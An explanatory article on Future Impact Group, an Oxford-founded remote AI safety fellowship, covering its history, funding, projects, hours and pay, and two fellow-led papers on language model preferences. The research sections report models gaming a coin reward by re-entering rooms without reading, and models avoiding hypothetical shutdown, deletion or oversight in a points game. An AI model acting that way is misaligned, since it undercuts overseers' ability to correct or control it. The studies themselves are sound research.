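# Future Impact Group and its part-time research fellowships

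## Founding, first rounds and funding, 2023 to 2024

Future Impact Group (FIG) is a small British organisation that places people on part-time, remote research projects under established researchers. Suryansh Mehta founded it in Oxford in 2023. Outside academics and policy researchers, called project leads, propose the projects and supervise the fellows, or "research associates", whom FIG recruits to work on them. Nearly all the projects now concern artificial intelligence, but this was not the case at first.

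### The field and its shortage of people

AI safety aims to make AI systems behave as their builders and users intend, and to keep their failures from doing serious harm. Much of it is engineering, in which researchers test models for dangerous abilities or look inside them to work out how they arrive at an answer. Some of it is closer to philosophy. Philosophers and economists both work on decision theory, the study of what rule a system should use to choose between actions when it has incomplete information. AI governance deals with the laws, institutions and agreements that steer how people build and use AI, including the difficult problem of how one country could check that another is keeping its promises.

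The study of digital minds is younger. A digital mind is an artificial system that has, or might have, mental states. The subject matters morally because of sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. On most views, a sentient being is a moral patient, which means its interests count for their own sake. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and makes grants, conceded in its *Request for Proposals* for a funding round that closed in July 2026 that no reliable method exists for telling whether an AI system is sentient. Longview worries that people might neglect the interests of systems that have them, or might attribute moral status to person-like software that has none and harm themselves economically or psychologically as a result.

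Funders sometimes pay professors to work on all this, but they also pay for programmes that bring in newcomers, because they think people are scarce. Longview considers the small number of people working on digital minds the main bottleneck to progress. In an earlier appeal to donors, preserved in Granted AI's *Digital Sentience Fund* listing, Longview called talent the "top bottleneck" and said it had about $2.5 million of vetted projects waiting for money. Longview named FIG among the good opportunities, along with MATS, a larger programme that pairs trainee AI safety researchers with mentors. Funders who worry about other global catastrophes spend money in a similar way. One funding call on catastrophic risk, which the Depression Center reposted, covers fellowships, internships, residencies and courses for people at any stage of a career.

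One concern about such programmes is that they may only find people who would have become researchers anyway. Longview appears to take this concern seriously, since it asks applicants for its own career fellowships what they would do without the money and gives priority to those who could not easily do the work otherwise.

### The founders and their argument

By his own account in *Our Vision for FIG*, a page that was online in July 2025, Mehta did research for grantmakers on cost-effective health and development programmes before moving to AI safety around the time ChatGPT appeared, in late 2022. For about the next two years, he helped write a textbook on the dangers of AI and worked with think tanks and laboratories in Britain and the United States. He writes that he set up FIG to help other people make the same kind of move.

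*Suryansh Mehta*, a profile on the site The Org, gives the most specific account of FIG's beginning. It dates FIG to August 2023 and describes it as five academic research groups under the name Oxford Future Impact Group, but does not name the groups or their subjects. Such profiles usually rest on what people have posted about their own careers, so the figure of five is probably Mehta's own and has no independent support. The profile also lists two jobs that help to explain FIG's later contacts. Mehta had been a visiting fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute whose staff went on to lead FIG projects, and had managed and edited the textbook at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit.

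Luke Dawes is FIG's managing director. He previously taught AI governance to officials from the UN, the EU, NATO and the British government for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI, and supported research on British AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Earlier, he was an Australian diplomat in Tehran. It is unclear when he joined FIG, but he was recruiting fellows by September 2024. He writes of being excited to "help found" FIG, although only Mehta, the president, has "co-founder" in his title. Both men still appear to be in charge. Company filings of 20 May 2026, reproduced by CorpSignals in *Future Impact Group Cic*, name Dawes as a director and both men as people with significant control. CorpSignals also counts a third director and a third person with significant control, but names neither.

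Mehta and Dawes argue that FIG is needed because most jobs on what they call the world's most pressing problems are full-time and in person, in "just a handful of cities", and because newcomers find it hard to decide which problem to take up. They say many people who could do good research therefore never start, and that a part-time, remote project lets someone try the work without giving up a job or a degree, or moving to London or San Francisco.

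The argument's premise about geography is plausible. Longview, which had no need to defend FIG's model, also described digital minds research in 2026 as concentrated in a small number of countries and institutions. Mehta and Dawes believe that a large pool of talent is excluded as a result, but this is harder to check because they don't estimate how many people are kept out by location or working hours. Supervision may also be the tighter constraint. A remote programme can accept a student in Nairobi as easily as one in Oxford, but someone experienced still has to read the drafts, and there are few such people anywhere. FIG in effect addresses this by using a little time from experienced people at other institutions.

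The format also limits how much research fellows can do. In Future Impact Group's *Our Fellowship*, the terms for spring 2025 were 5 to 10 hours a week for 12 weeks, which is 60 to 120 hours in total, or roughly one and a half to three weeks of full-time work. That is enough time for fellows to find out whether they like research, and perhaps to do part of a larger paper, but not much time to become a researcher. The founders' argument is best read as a claim about who gets to start doing research.

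### From many subjects to one

That argument is not specific to AI, and FIG did not at first limit itself to AI. Mehta and Dawes describe the work since 2023 as ranging from digital minds to global health. A photograph on their page shows a participant, Yuqi Liang, presenting work on global priorities, the study of which problems most deserve attention and money. This breadth is a little surprising, because Mehta had already turned to AI before he set up FIG.

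In spring 2024 FIG held what it called a Research Residency. The public record of it is a caption in *Our Fellowship*, under a picture of the philosopher Elliott Thornley, one of the project leads, watching a presentation. FIG calls its fellowship "remote-first", but the residency seems to have been held in person. FIG does not say where it took place, how long it lasted or how many fellows attended.

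Dawes announced on 18 September 2024 that the next round was open, according to *Application announcements*, an index on the EA Forum. The forum is the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The deadline was 28 September. Applicants could choose projects with researchers at Google DeepMind on the limits of interpretability, meaning how far anyone can read a model's inner workings, or with staff of METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. GovAI researchers offered projects on labour markets and British policy. Other project leads came from the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, the Center for Reducing Suffering and Polaris Ventures, with topics that included digital sentience, ideological fanaticism and the risk of suffering on a vast scale. Dawes also cited papers by earlier participants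 and job offers they had received.

By then, global health was no longer on the list. Fanaticism and large-scale suffering seem to be the last topics left from the wider programme. They are not strictly AI topics, though people who study them often have AI in mind. When applications for the following round opened on 13 February 2025, FIG offered only two strands, AI Policy and Philosophy for Safe AI. The second is FIG's name for projects that apply academic philosophy to the safety of advanced systems, and at that point it included the work on AI sentience. By the Winter 2025 round, as advertised on the listings site andpurpose.world, AI Sentience had become a separate strand.

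FIG was still rather improvised. For the spring 2025 round, its *ai philosophy* page invited postgraduates in computer science and philosophy, people with machine learning experience, specialists in decision and game theory, and well-read generalists who could show good written work. The *ai policy* page carried the same paragraph, presumably copied across without revision, so people applying to advise governments read that they would spend their hours on "foundational philosophical issues".

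The one reason Mehta and Dawes give for the narrowing is that these areas could have an outsized effect on the long-term future. They had founded FIG on a different kind of claim, the case for part-time, remote work. That case applies to malaria research as well as to AI policy, so someone could fully accept it and still think FIG chose the wrong problem. Funding may also have encouraged the narrowing, since the one large grant on record came from a funder's programme on global catastrophic risks.

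### A company in London, a programme online

FIG became a separate legal entity on 23 September 2024, according to the company listing *Future Impact Group CIC*. Dawes had announced that month's round five days earlier, and applications were still open. CIC stands for community interest company, a form that British law has offered since 2005 to businesses whose purpose is to benefit a community. Before a company can become a CIC, a regulator must accept that a reasonable person could see its activities as serving that purpose. An "asset lock" then restricts what the company can do with its money and property, so it cannot simply share them out among the people who control it. A CIC gets no charitable tax reliefs, but it has more freedom than a charity to pay its directors.

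FIG is also a company limited by guarantee, so it has no shares. Its members instead promise to contribute a small sum if the company fails. CorpSignals lists three "owners", each with at least 25%, but without shares this must refer to control, most likely votes, rather than a stake they could sell.

FIG's registered address is 71-75 Shelton Street in Covent Garden, London. CorpSignals counts 110,042 companies at that address and concludes that it is probably virtual, a place to receive official post. FIG is therefore "Oxford-based" mainly in a historical sense. Mehta took both his degrees at the University of Oxford, the first groups formed under the Oxford name, and The Org still lists him in the city. The company is legally separate from the university, and its fellows can live anywhere. The Winter 2025 round was open to applicants worldwide.

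### The Open Philanthropy grant and the accounts

Only one grant to FIG has a clear public record. It is for $219,133 and was recommended by Open Philanthropy, the American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. The grant came under Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, its programme for getting more people into work on threats such as engineered pandemics and advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's grants are usually described as "recommended" because it chose them while a foundation, most often Good Ventures, paid them. Good Ventures describes the purpose as support for a research mentorship programme in "AI safety, AI policy, and other areas", which could still include FIG's older interests.

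The date of the grant is less certain. A grants aggregator lists it as December 2024, while the short description from Good Ventures gives the amount and purpose but no date. If December is right, the money arrived after the September call and can't have launched the 2023 groups or the spring residency, unless it repaid costs that FIG had already covered. Who paid for the groups and the residency is not public.

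The grant was large for a new organisation but modest for Open Philanthropy. The funder had earlier recommended two grants totalling $1,586,224, about seven times as much, for the Research Scholars Programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to hire scholars. The FIG grant shows that a major funder thought the programme worth backing. However, The Org lists a research fellowship at Open Philanthropy among Mehta's earlier posts, which makes the grant weaker evidence of an outsider's judgement. Such overlaps are common in a field this small, and nothing on record suggests that this one affected the decision.

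Longview's appeal for the Digital Sentience Fund presented FIG as something donors could support, but it does not show that any did. By 2026 the relationship had changed, and Longview announced that FIG would help review applications for its career development fellowships in digital minds and would arrange networking. One example of a good candidate in the same call is someone who has been through a programme "such as MATS or FIG" and wants to keep working with their mentor. FIG was therefore helping to assess applicants who were likely to include its own former fellows. The call contains no rule for handling this and does not mention a fee to FIG for the work.

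No other grant to FIG seems to have a published amount, and FIG has not published a list of its donors or its total income. Its accounts may not provide this information either. *Future Impact Group CIC* lists accounts made up to 30 September 2025, which would cover the company's first year, but reproduces no figures, and CorpSignals marks turnover, balance sheet and number of employees as unreported. Small companies in Britain can generally file little more than a balance sheet, which would show how much money FIG had on that date but not who gave it. The report that every community interest company must file with its accounts may be more useful, because it covers what the company did for its community and what it paid its directors. FIG's next accounts are due by 30 June 2027.

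## How a fellowship project works, 2025 to 2026

The spring 2025 round was the first that FIG launched as a company, and it has the fullest public record. FIG posted 31 project listings online, on two long pages, one for AI Policy and one for Philosophy for Safe AI. Each listing typically gives the project lead's name and post, a few paragraphs on the research, the kind of person the lead wants and what the fellow should produce, so applicants were choosing a supervisor and a task as much as a programme.

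### The three strands

AI Policy, with 15 listings, was the most varied strand. Future Impact Group described it as research "to inform governments' responses to AI", which fit many of the projects. Saad Siddiqui and Isabella Duan of the Safe AI Forum wanted to know whether states could make if-then commitments, agreeing in advance what each will do if a particular danger from AI appears. AI companies already make similar promises about their own models. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, proposed checking whether companies release models later in Britain and the EU than in the United States, and why. Other listings were closer to assistance than research. Rob Trager and Nick Caputo of the Oxford Martin School needed someone to write briefing papers and help with logistics for meetings on open-source AI, held with a Harvard research centre.

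The philosophy page had nine listings on AI safety and seven on AI sentience. Elliott Thornley offered topics in constructive decision theory, which uses ideas about rational choice to design artificial agents. One question he suggested was whether people could keep agents under control by training them to be impatient, presumably because an impatient agent has less to gain from a long scheme. Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation had mostly developed a theory of what separates a threat from an offer, and needed experiments on AI agents to test it.

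On the sentience side, Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, was building a model to estimate the probability that AI systems are conscious. Andreas Mogensen of the Global Priorities Institute wondered whether a system without a body could have emotions, since many psychologists tie emotion to bodily states. By Winter 2025, FIG listed AI Sentience as a separate strand.

Some projects gave fellows much more freedom than others to choose their own question. Thornley and Anderljung were happy for fellows to do so. Hammond, in another of his projects, already had a formal definition of cooperative intelligence, the ability to work well with others. He wanted a fellow to survey earlier definitions and relate them to his, and in return the fellow would be one of the report's main authors. For someone with a few hours a week, the narrower job may well be the better offer,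 since Hammond has already done the hardest part.

### Applying

Applications opened on 13 February 2025 and closed at the end of 8 March. FIG considered them as they arrived, encouraged people to apply early and invited anyone who needed an extension to ask for one. In late March, according to its timetable, FIG and the project lead would both interview selected candidates. Decisions followed in April, and successful applicants joined FIG's online platform, met their team and started work the same month.

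Some of the leads seem to have planned around a different timetable. Trager and Caputo expected their open-source project to begin at the end of February, before applications closed. Trager also planned to publish a research agenda on AI risk management in April, when a fellow on the standard timetable would have only just arrived. FIG may have filled those places early, or the dates may have slipped.

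Entry requirements also varied by project. Mauricio B, a policy researcher in Washington, set no firm requirements for a review of how funders can speed up AI safety research. The Center for AI Safety wanted people who had co-authored a machine learning conference paper. METR wanted researchers with several first-author papers or years of experience at a leading AI company, and was mainly interested in hiring them full-time. Chi Nguyen, an independent researcher, would accept philosophers who knew little about Newcomb-like problems, puzzles in which someone has already predicted the choice an agent is about to make. They first had to do 15 hours of reading, a quarter of the minimum total time FIG asked of fellows.

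FIG does not seem to have published how many people apply or how many it accepts. The 31 listings suggest a few dozen fellows in spring 2025, but this is a guess, since some leads wanted several people and others may have found nobody. The nearest equivalent is the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which is also part-time and remote and pairs newcomers with mentors for three months. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026 and called this the largest round of any AI safety research fellowship up to then. One successful applicant, yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, put the acceptance rate at about 18% for SPAR's autumn 2025 round and about 1% for ERA, a paid fellowship held in person. These are one applicant's recollections, but a gap that wide would make sense if remote, unpaid places are easier to create and fewer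 people compete for each.

### Twelve weeks with a project lead

Once a project starts, the lead sets the question and direction and comments on drafts. FIG provides most of the other support: coworking sessions, help when something goes wrong, career guidance, guest speakers, research sprints, and events to open and close the round. This division is sensible because a small staff could hardly judge drafts on both growth statistics and theories of emotion, but it can notice when a fellow and a lead have stopped talking.

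Leonard Dung, a philosopher then at Ruhr-University Bochum, gave the clearest plan for the 12 weeks. His listing on AI moral patiency and safety, on Future Impact Group's philosophy page, offers ten topics and invites applicants to suggest their own. One topic is how to measure what makes an AI system's life go better or worse. Another is the objection that some theories count too many things as moral patients, because a theory that includes AI systems might also have to include companies. Several topics concern safety, such as the evidence that AI systems seek power.

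In the first month, Dung's fellow would read enough of the literature to get a sense of the most important considerations. In the second, the fellow would work on understanding those arguments properly and outline a paper. In the third, the fellow would begin writing. After that, the fellow could continue alone or with Dung, depending on what both wanted.

At 5 to 10 hours a week, each of those months contains 20 to 40 hours of work. A fellow would have at most the equivalent of one full-time week to get an overview of a philosophical literature. Dung's plan is realistic because it doesn't require a finished paper by the end of the round. His stated goal was for the fellow to build expertise by distilling what others had written and, ideally, to produce a paper, possibly a joint one.

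Dung promised close collaboration throughout, but other leads offered much less contact. Anderljung told applicants for independent projects that they would mostly get written feedback, roughly once a fortnight or about six times over 12 weeks, with meetings to set the general direction or make introductions. Brad Saad, a philosopher at the Global Priorities Institute, tentatively planned a weekly group meeting where all his fellows would report progress and get feedback. A group meeting takes less of the lead's time than separate calls, and fellows learn from the comments on one another's work.

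Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, ran his project more like a research desk. He would ask for a memo of two to four pages on a topic such as one country's rules for buying AI systems, usually due in two to seven days. Fellows could expect to write about two a week, which would leave two and a half to five hours for each. They would get quick, frequent practice, but Krier wanted the memos to need very little editing, so fellows would have to be good at the work already.

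Like Krier, other leads wanted people who needed little help. In 14 of the 31 listings, the lead asks for someone autonomous, self-led or able to work without close supervision. Lucius Caviola, who studies public attitudes to digital minds, wanted a fellow with significant research experience who was prepared for "minimal guidance". Many leads evidently wanted people who could already do research and lacked only a connection to the field. This partly conflicts with Mehta and Dawes's argument that part-time work offers would-be researchers a way in. Choosing experienced fellows may be the best use of a busy expert's time, but it leaves fewer places for people new to research.

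### Hours

The 5-to-10-hour week dates from FIG's student origins. Mehta organised Oxford Philosophy for Safe AI, which was probably one of the five groups that FIG began with. It asked members to spend the same weekly hours on a short project each term. Those hours suit someone taking a degree, but FIG has since asked for more hours.

*FIG Winter 2025 Fellowship*, a notice on the effective altruism movement's opportunities board, gives a minimum of 8 hours a week for the Winter 2025 round, which had a deadline of 19 October. The latest round with a public record had a deadline of 13 February 2026 and consisted of three policy projects with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *FIG Fellowship with Yoshua Bengio*, on the same board, gives the commitment as about 10 hours or more. The board states that AI generated the text of both notices, so the wording may not be FIG's own, but andpurpose.world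 also gives 8 hours for Winter 2025. In spring 2025, the Center for AI Safety set its own terms and asked for at least 15 hours.

| Round or project | Hours a week | Hours over 12 weeks | Equivalent in 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIG, spring 2025 | 5 to 10 | 60 to 120 | 1.5 to 3 |
| FIG, Winter 2025 | 8 or more | 96 or more | 2.4 or more |
| FIG with Yoshua Bengio, early 2026 | about 10 or more | about 120 or more | about 3 or more |
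| Center for AI Safety research, spring 2025 | 15 or more | 180 or more | 4.5 or more |

FIG's minimum therefore doubled in a year, although the Bengio projects may be a special case. The Center for AI Safety asked for the most time and was the most confident about results, telling applicants that its research usually leads to a paper at a leading machine learning conference. In a separate listing for magazine-style articles, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, estimated that an article of 1,000 to 2,000 words would take at least 20 hours. At that rate, a fellow working 60 hours could write up to three.

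Projects can continue past the 12-week limit. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expected it would take three to six months to publish his group's report on how the US executive branch should respond to very advanced AI. Patrick Butlin, a philosopher at the Global Priorities Institute, wanted a literature summary of 8 to 15 pages by the end of the round, and said he might invite the fellow to keep working with him later in 2025 if it went well. The first 12 weeks could thus serve as a trial before the lead and the fellow decided whether to attempt something bigger. In 2026 Longview Philanthropy offered stipends that could pay for this further work in digital minds research.

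### Pay

Only two of the spring 2025 listings included pay for part-time work, and both were for writing memos on request. Google DeepMind would pay Krier's fellows at an unstated rate. Longview would pay £30 to £50 an hour for short documents explaining grants and AI policy to wealthy donors. A fellow working 5 to 10 hours a week for 12 weeks at Longview's rates would earn £1,800 to £6,000, but Longview offered work only as it arose. A third project, on AI and employment with Julian Jacobs of Google DeepMind, "may be funded".

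The other leads mostly offered experience, contacts and the chance of a publication, which is common for part-time programmes. Arcadia Impact's AI governance taskforce, for example, was also remote, asked for 8 hours a week over 12 weeks in summer 2026, and told applicants it was unpaid. The website andpurpose.world lists the Winter 2025 FIG fellowship as "Funded" but gives no amount or recipient, so it is unclear whether FIG had started to pay its fellows.

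Unpaid work weakens the argument that the fellowships widen access. Fellows do not have to move to London, but most have to work 60 hours or more without pay, which is easier for people with savings or a comfortable job. Krier's fellows were paid, but they needed full working rights where they lived and had to be available for urgent requests during British business hours. They were also writing for an AI company, which fits oddly with a strand meant to inform governments.

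Mehta led the Longview project. FIG's page names him as both co-founder of FIG and content director at Longview, so he was using his own programme to recruit paid writers for his other employer. FIG was open about this. But FIG and the project lead are supposed to interview candidates separately, and on this project Mehta held both roles, unless Dawes or a colleague stepped in. Longview has also recommended FIG to donors and enlisted it to help review applications, but this support is weaker evidence of FIG's merit because Mehta was on Longview's senior staff, at least in early 2025. The memos were confidential, so outsiders can't judge their quality, though fellows could put the work on their CVs and ask for a reference.

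### What full-time work adds

GovAI makes a good comparison because Anderljung helps to run it and has also supervised for FIG. According to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, fellows worked full-time in its London office from 8 June to 28 August. This lasted 12 weeks, like a FIG round, but at 40 hours a week it comes to 480 hours, four to eight times what FIG asked for in spring 2025. GovAI's fellows spend the first two weeks exploring the field before they settle on a proposal, which is more working time than a FIG fellow on the minimum commitment would spend on an entire project.

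GovAI also paid £12,000, or about £25 an hour, and helped with travel to London. The hourly rate is lower than Longview's, but the income is steady enough to live on for three months. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* will run from 18 January to 9 April on much the same terms.

Relative to the hours they work, FIG fellows may get as much attention from their lead as full-time fellows do, or more. GovAI's fellows meet their supervisors weekly, so each meeting covers about 40 hours of work, while Anderljung's fortnightly comments for FIG would cover 10 to 20 hours. But FIG fellows miss the other benefits of a shared office, including research managers, seminars, discussions of unfinished work, and lunch with people who know the subject. FIG's online sessions can replace only some of these.

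GovAI asks for much more in return. Its selection process includes a written application, an automated assessment of about 20 minutes, a paid work test and an interview, with decisions in March for a June start. Fellows have to leave a job or interrupt a degree, and some need a visa, which GovAI can sponsor. It sometimes adjusts the terms for exceptional senior candidates, but everyone else has to be in London. GovAI's fellowship is better in almost every respect for someone who is interested in governance and free to move. FIG is useful to people who can't move, or who want to work on decision theory or AI sentience, which are outside GovAI's field.

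Sentient Futures, which works on AI safety and the welfare of non-human beings, says it modelled its Project Incubator on SPAR and FIG. In spring 2026 the incubator had 34 mentors, 93 mentees and 52 projects. It had advertised 39 mentors, so a few may have dropped out. FIG has not published comparable figures about itself. Participants in the incubator could join a mentor's project or bring their own. They could submit a polished draft or a prototype as the final product, which is reasonable given how little can be finished in two or three months.

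The incubator's results suggest that the format suits benchmarks. In a request for computing funds, Sentient Futures reports that the UK AI Security Institute's public collection of AI tests now includes two benchmarks from the spring round. One checks whether an AI travel agent avoids booking bullfights and other entertainments that exploit animals. A test like that has a clear end point, and a small team can build it in its spare time, which is less clearly true of an original paper on moral patiency. Sentient Futures planned to grow to about 100 mentors and as many as 200 mentees in autumn 2026, which meant nearly tripling the number of mentors within a few months.

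## Research on AI preferences and digital minds, 2025 to 2026

Leonard Dung's listing for spring 2025 mostly promised a fellow three months of reading and the start of a paper, but the fellow, Valen Tagliabue, ended up building experiments. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) examines whether an AI system's preferences could be evidence about its welfare. Tagliabue and Dung state that the paper came from a FIG project with Tagliabue as fellow and Dung as lead. Tagliabue developed the core of the design, ran the experiments and wrote most of the first draft. The main sessions ran from 24 to 31 July, when a 12-week fellowship that began in April would already have ended. They put the paper online on 7 September 2025 and revised it on 20 May 2026.

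### Why preferences might matter

A being's welfare is what is good for it for its own sake. On many theories, a being is better off, other things equal, when more of its preferences are satisfied, so knowing an AI system's preferences would give a rough guide to what helps or harms it. Tagliabue and Dung ask how to measure the welfare of language models, assuming that models might have welfare rather than trying to show that they do.

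Asking a model about its feelings is unreliable, because a company can train it to deny having any or to insist that it is suffering. Animal welfare researchers can't ask animals, so they watch what animals choose and how much they will put up with to get it, for example by making them push through a weighted door to reach food. Tagliabue and Dung combined the two approaches. They argue that if a model's statements and choices agree across many conditions, the most plausible explanation is that both measure the same thing.

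### The Agent Think Tank

The first experiment tested Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, all released by Anthropic in 2025. The researchers asked each model what it would like to talk about, using three wordings 100 times each, and had another model extract keywords from the answers. When the models were asked what they would most like to discuss or work on if they could select anything, "consciousness" came up 80 times for Sonnet 4 and 74 times for Opus 4, while Sonnet 3.7 favoured "AI", with 78 mentions. The results changed with the wording. When invited to talk about anything it liked, Opus 4 wrote about liminal spaces and bioluminescence, and "consciousness" was no longer among its ten most frequent keywords.

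The models then entered a virtual environment, the Agent Think Tank, with a hallway and four rooms containing 20 letters each. One room had letters about the model's own stated interests. The others held coding problems, repetitive tasks such as making lists, and criticism that belittled the model. Each session began with a tour that showed the model the first 25 words of every letter. After that it could move around, read letters or wait, and it replied to each letter it read. The software shuffled the rooms and letters between sessions.

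In one condition, the model could explore freely. In another, it started with 200 coins and, after reading four letters, had to pay to enter a room: 20 coins for its favourite topics, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks, and 2 for criticism. In a third, the model earned coins for entering rooms, with 20 for the criticism room and only 2 for its favourite topics. Each model did ten sessions per condition, for a total of 90.

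| Model | Condition | Share of letters on favourite topics | Favourite-topic letters per session | Critical letters per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Free | 42% | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Opus 4 | Cost | 36% | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Opus 4 | Reward | 33% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Sonnet 4 | Free | 55% | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Sonnet 4 | Cost | 28% | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Sonnet 4 | Reward | 25% | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Free | 26% | 2.7 | 2.4 |
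| Sonnet 3.7 | Cost | 27% | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Reward | 19% | 2.3 | 5.8 |

These are the paper's averages, which sometimes differ slightly from its session records (the 4.0 for Opus 4 should be 4.4). A model with no preference would take about 25% of its letters from each room. When they could explore freely, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 clearly favoured the topics they had named, and Sonnet 4 started in the room with its named topic in all ten sessions. Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no preference.

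The coins disrupted this pattern. When the criticism room paid ten times as much, Opus 4 still read most about its favourite topics, but by a margin of only 0.3 letters a session. Sonnet 4 switched to the criticism room, and Sonnet 3.7 did so most thoroughly, collecting an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes by walking in and out, often without reading anything. Opus 4 also exploited the payments in a few sessions, but in another it wrote that it had to resist the temptation to accumulate coins, and stopped in the hallway.

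Tagliabue and Dung argue that even a share of around 25% suggests a strong preference when the favourite room costs ten times as much as the cheapest, since buyers normally cut back as prices rise. This seems too generous, because the models paid only to enter a room, could then read as many letters as they liked, and had no other use for the coins. In the eight cost sessions with a recorded final balance, Opus 4 finished with an average of 154 of its 200 coins, so the price can hardly have been a burden. Tagliabue and Dung accept that they never told the models what coins were worth and that charging for entry may have been a flaw. They reply that the models would all have behaved alike if the task had only been about coins. But some of the differences may come from how well each model understood the rules. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of money when it had plenty, and Sonnet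 4 did not understand that it could stay in a room after paying once.

### The wellbeing questionnaire

For the second experiment, Tagliabue and Dung adapted the Ryff scale, a questionnaire psychologists use to measure things like autonomy, personal growth and purpose in life. It has 42 statements, each rated from 1 to 7, so total scores run from 42 to 294. Most of the models they tried refused to answer questions about themselves, some 80 to 100% of the time, so they used the same three Claude models and Hermes 3, an open model based on Llama 3.1.

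The researchers put each statement to a fresh copy of the model, with no memory of its other answers, and repeated the questionnaire 20 times per condition. They then added instructions and tasks that should not affect anyone's wellbeing. The model had to put its answer in a code block, end sentences with a mathematical symbol, or add a flower emoji after every word. In two other versions, it first rated a sad fictional dialogue for publication in a newspaper or had to pretend to dislike cats.

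| Model | Plain | Code block | Symbols | Flowers | Dialogue | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 178 | 204 | 194 | 199 | 199 | 195 |
| Sonnet 4 | 170 | 191 | 172 | 175 | 202 | 198 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 210 | 213 | 194 | Too many refusals | 253 | 236 |
| Hermes 3 | 161 | 165 | 173 | 183 | 167 | 155 |

Of the 19 comparisons with usable data, 16 showed a statistically significant change. The largest was for Sonnet 3.7, whose reported wellbeing rose by 43 points after it assessed the dialogue. Whatever these scores measure, it is not a single stable state, as the paper states.

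Within any one condition, however, a model's answers were mostly consistent with each other, even though separate copies of the model had given them and half the statements were worded in reverse. The paper compares this to nudging a radio dial and landing on another complete station.

At least in the plain condition, the models may just have been hedging. A model that answered "neither agree nor disagree" to everything would score 168 and pass the paper's consistency check perfectly, since the check measures how widely the answers within each theme vary. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Hermes 3 all started within 10 points of 168. Tagliabue and Dung warn that models trained to express uncertainty about themselves may drift to the middle of the scale. Perhaps the extra tasks made these models hedge less, which would explain why most of the scores went up. It would not explain the result for Sonnet 3.7,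 which started much higher. The raw answers are public, so someone could check this by counting the neutral ones.

### What agreement between words and choices can show

The paper's best evidence therefore comes from the free exploration by two closely related models, in which the models' statements matched their behavior fairly well. Why they matched remains an open question.

The models' behavior may have causes other than conscious experience. Tagliabue and Dung say that they are measuring preferences rather than consciousness. They use "preference" in a thin sense, to mean a stable match between a model's stated interests and its choices. Some philosophers think that real preferences require consciousness or a particular internal structure. If they are right, the experiments do not establish that the models have preferences, let alone welfare.

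A more awkward possibility is that training produced both the words and the behaviour. If Anthropic's training made Opus 4 likely to write about consciousness whenever it has a free choice, the model would both name consciousness as its favourite topic and pick the letters about it, so the two measures would agree without being independent. The paper addresses a narrower worry, that the models were trying to please the user, and answers that the four rooms gave no hint of what any user wanted. That is a reasonable answer, but a habit from training could appear without such hints. Evolution and upbringing also shape both what people say they like and what they choose, and nobody concludes from this that people lack preferences. A common origin in training is a problem only if nothing like a preference links the training to the model's words and choices, and behavioural tests alone probably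 can't settle whether something does.

The method also assumes that models can report on their own states. Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities, another FIG project lead, doubts this. In an opinion brief summarised in the AI Cognition Initiative's *Research Publications*, Shiller argues that training gives models no incentive to introspect and that the experiments which seem to show introspection have other explanations. If so, comparing a model's account of its favourite topics with its choices of room only compares one kind of behaviour with another.

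The authors say they are "currently uncertain whether our methods successfully measure the welfare state" of the models. They consider the Agent Think Tank the more promising method and have less confidence in questionnaires that nobody has checked against behaviour. They present the work as a proof of concept that may be useful for later systems, which is about as much as the results support. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication.

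### A stricter test by another fellow

The closest thing to a follow-up, *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025), also came from FIG. The paper lists Luhan Mikaelson as a FIG fellow, and Shiller and Clatterbuck work at Rethink Priorities. The three tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a simple game. They cite the earlier paper but used different models and a different method.

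In their game, the model picks 1, 2 or 3 and gets that many points. In five versions, picking 3 also brings a hypothetical penalty: less computing power, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown or deletion. The prompt rates the penalty from 0 to 10. In a sixth version, picking 2 earns the model free time. The researchers ran each version 50 times at every level. A model that cared about the consequence should give up the extra point more often as the rating rises.

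Of the 48 combinations of model and scenario, 23 showed a statistically significant effect, but the paper counted only 5 (10.4%) as coherent preferences and found no trade-off in 26. Claude Opus 4.1 was sensitive only to deletion, which it avoided as soon as the risk was above zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the risk until it reached about 50%. Neither model gave up any points for free time, at any level. In the Agent Think Tank, by contrast, Opus 4 spent much of its time pausing in the hallway or a room when it could have read more letters.

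Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that current systems lack unified preferences, but their evidence is weaker than the 10.4% figure suggests. The prompt tells the model that its goal is to maximise points, so a model that always picks 3 may just be following instructions. The scoring is also harsh, because a model's choices count as coherent only if they never reverse direction between one level and the next, and with 50 samples per level a reversal can easily be chance. GPT-4o went from almost always taking the points to almost never taking them as the capability restrictions grew, yet it was still classed as "weak". The researchers admit that their thresholds are somewhat arbitrary.

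The researchers also checked whether the models were only protecting their ability to score in later rounds, by telling them that this round was the last. Gemini 2.5 Pro's behavior hardly changed, which counts against that explanation. GPT-5's aversion to capability restrictions was no longer statistically significant, which the researchers take as partial support for it. But the estimated effect only shrank from 0.20 to 0.16, and this check used 10 samples per level instead of 50, so the loss of significance may be mostly due to the smaller sample.

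The two FIG papers cover different models, so they don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that whether a model appears to have preferences depends heavily on how researchers ask.

### Research ethics, counting minds and bodies

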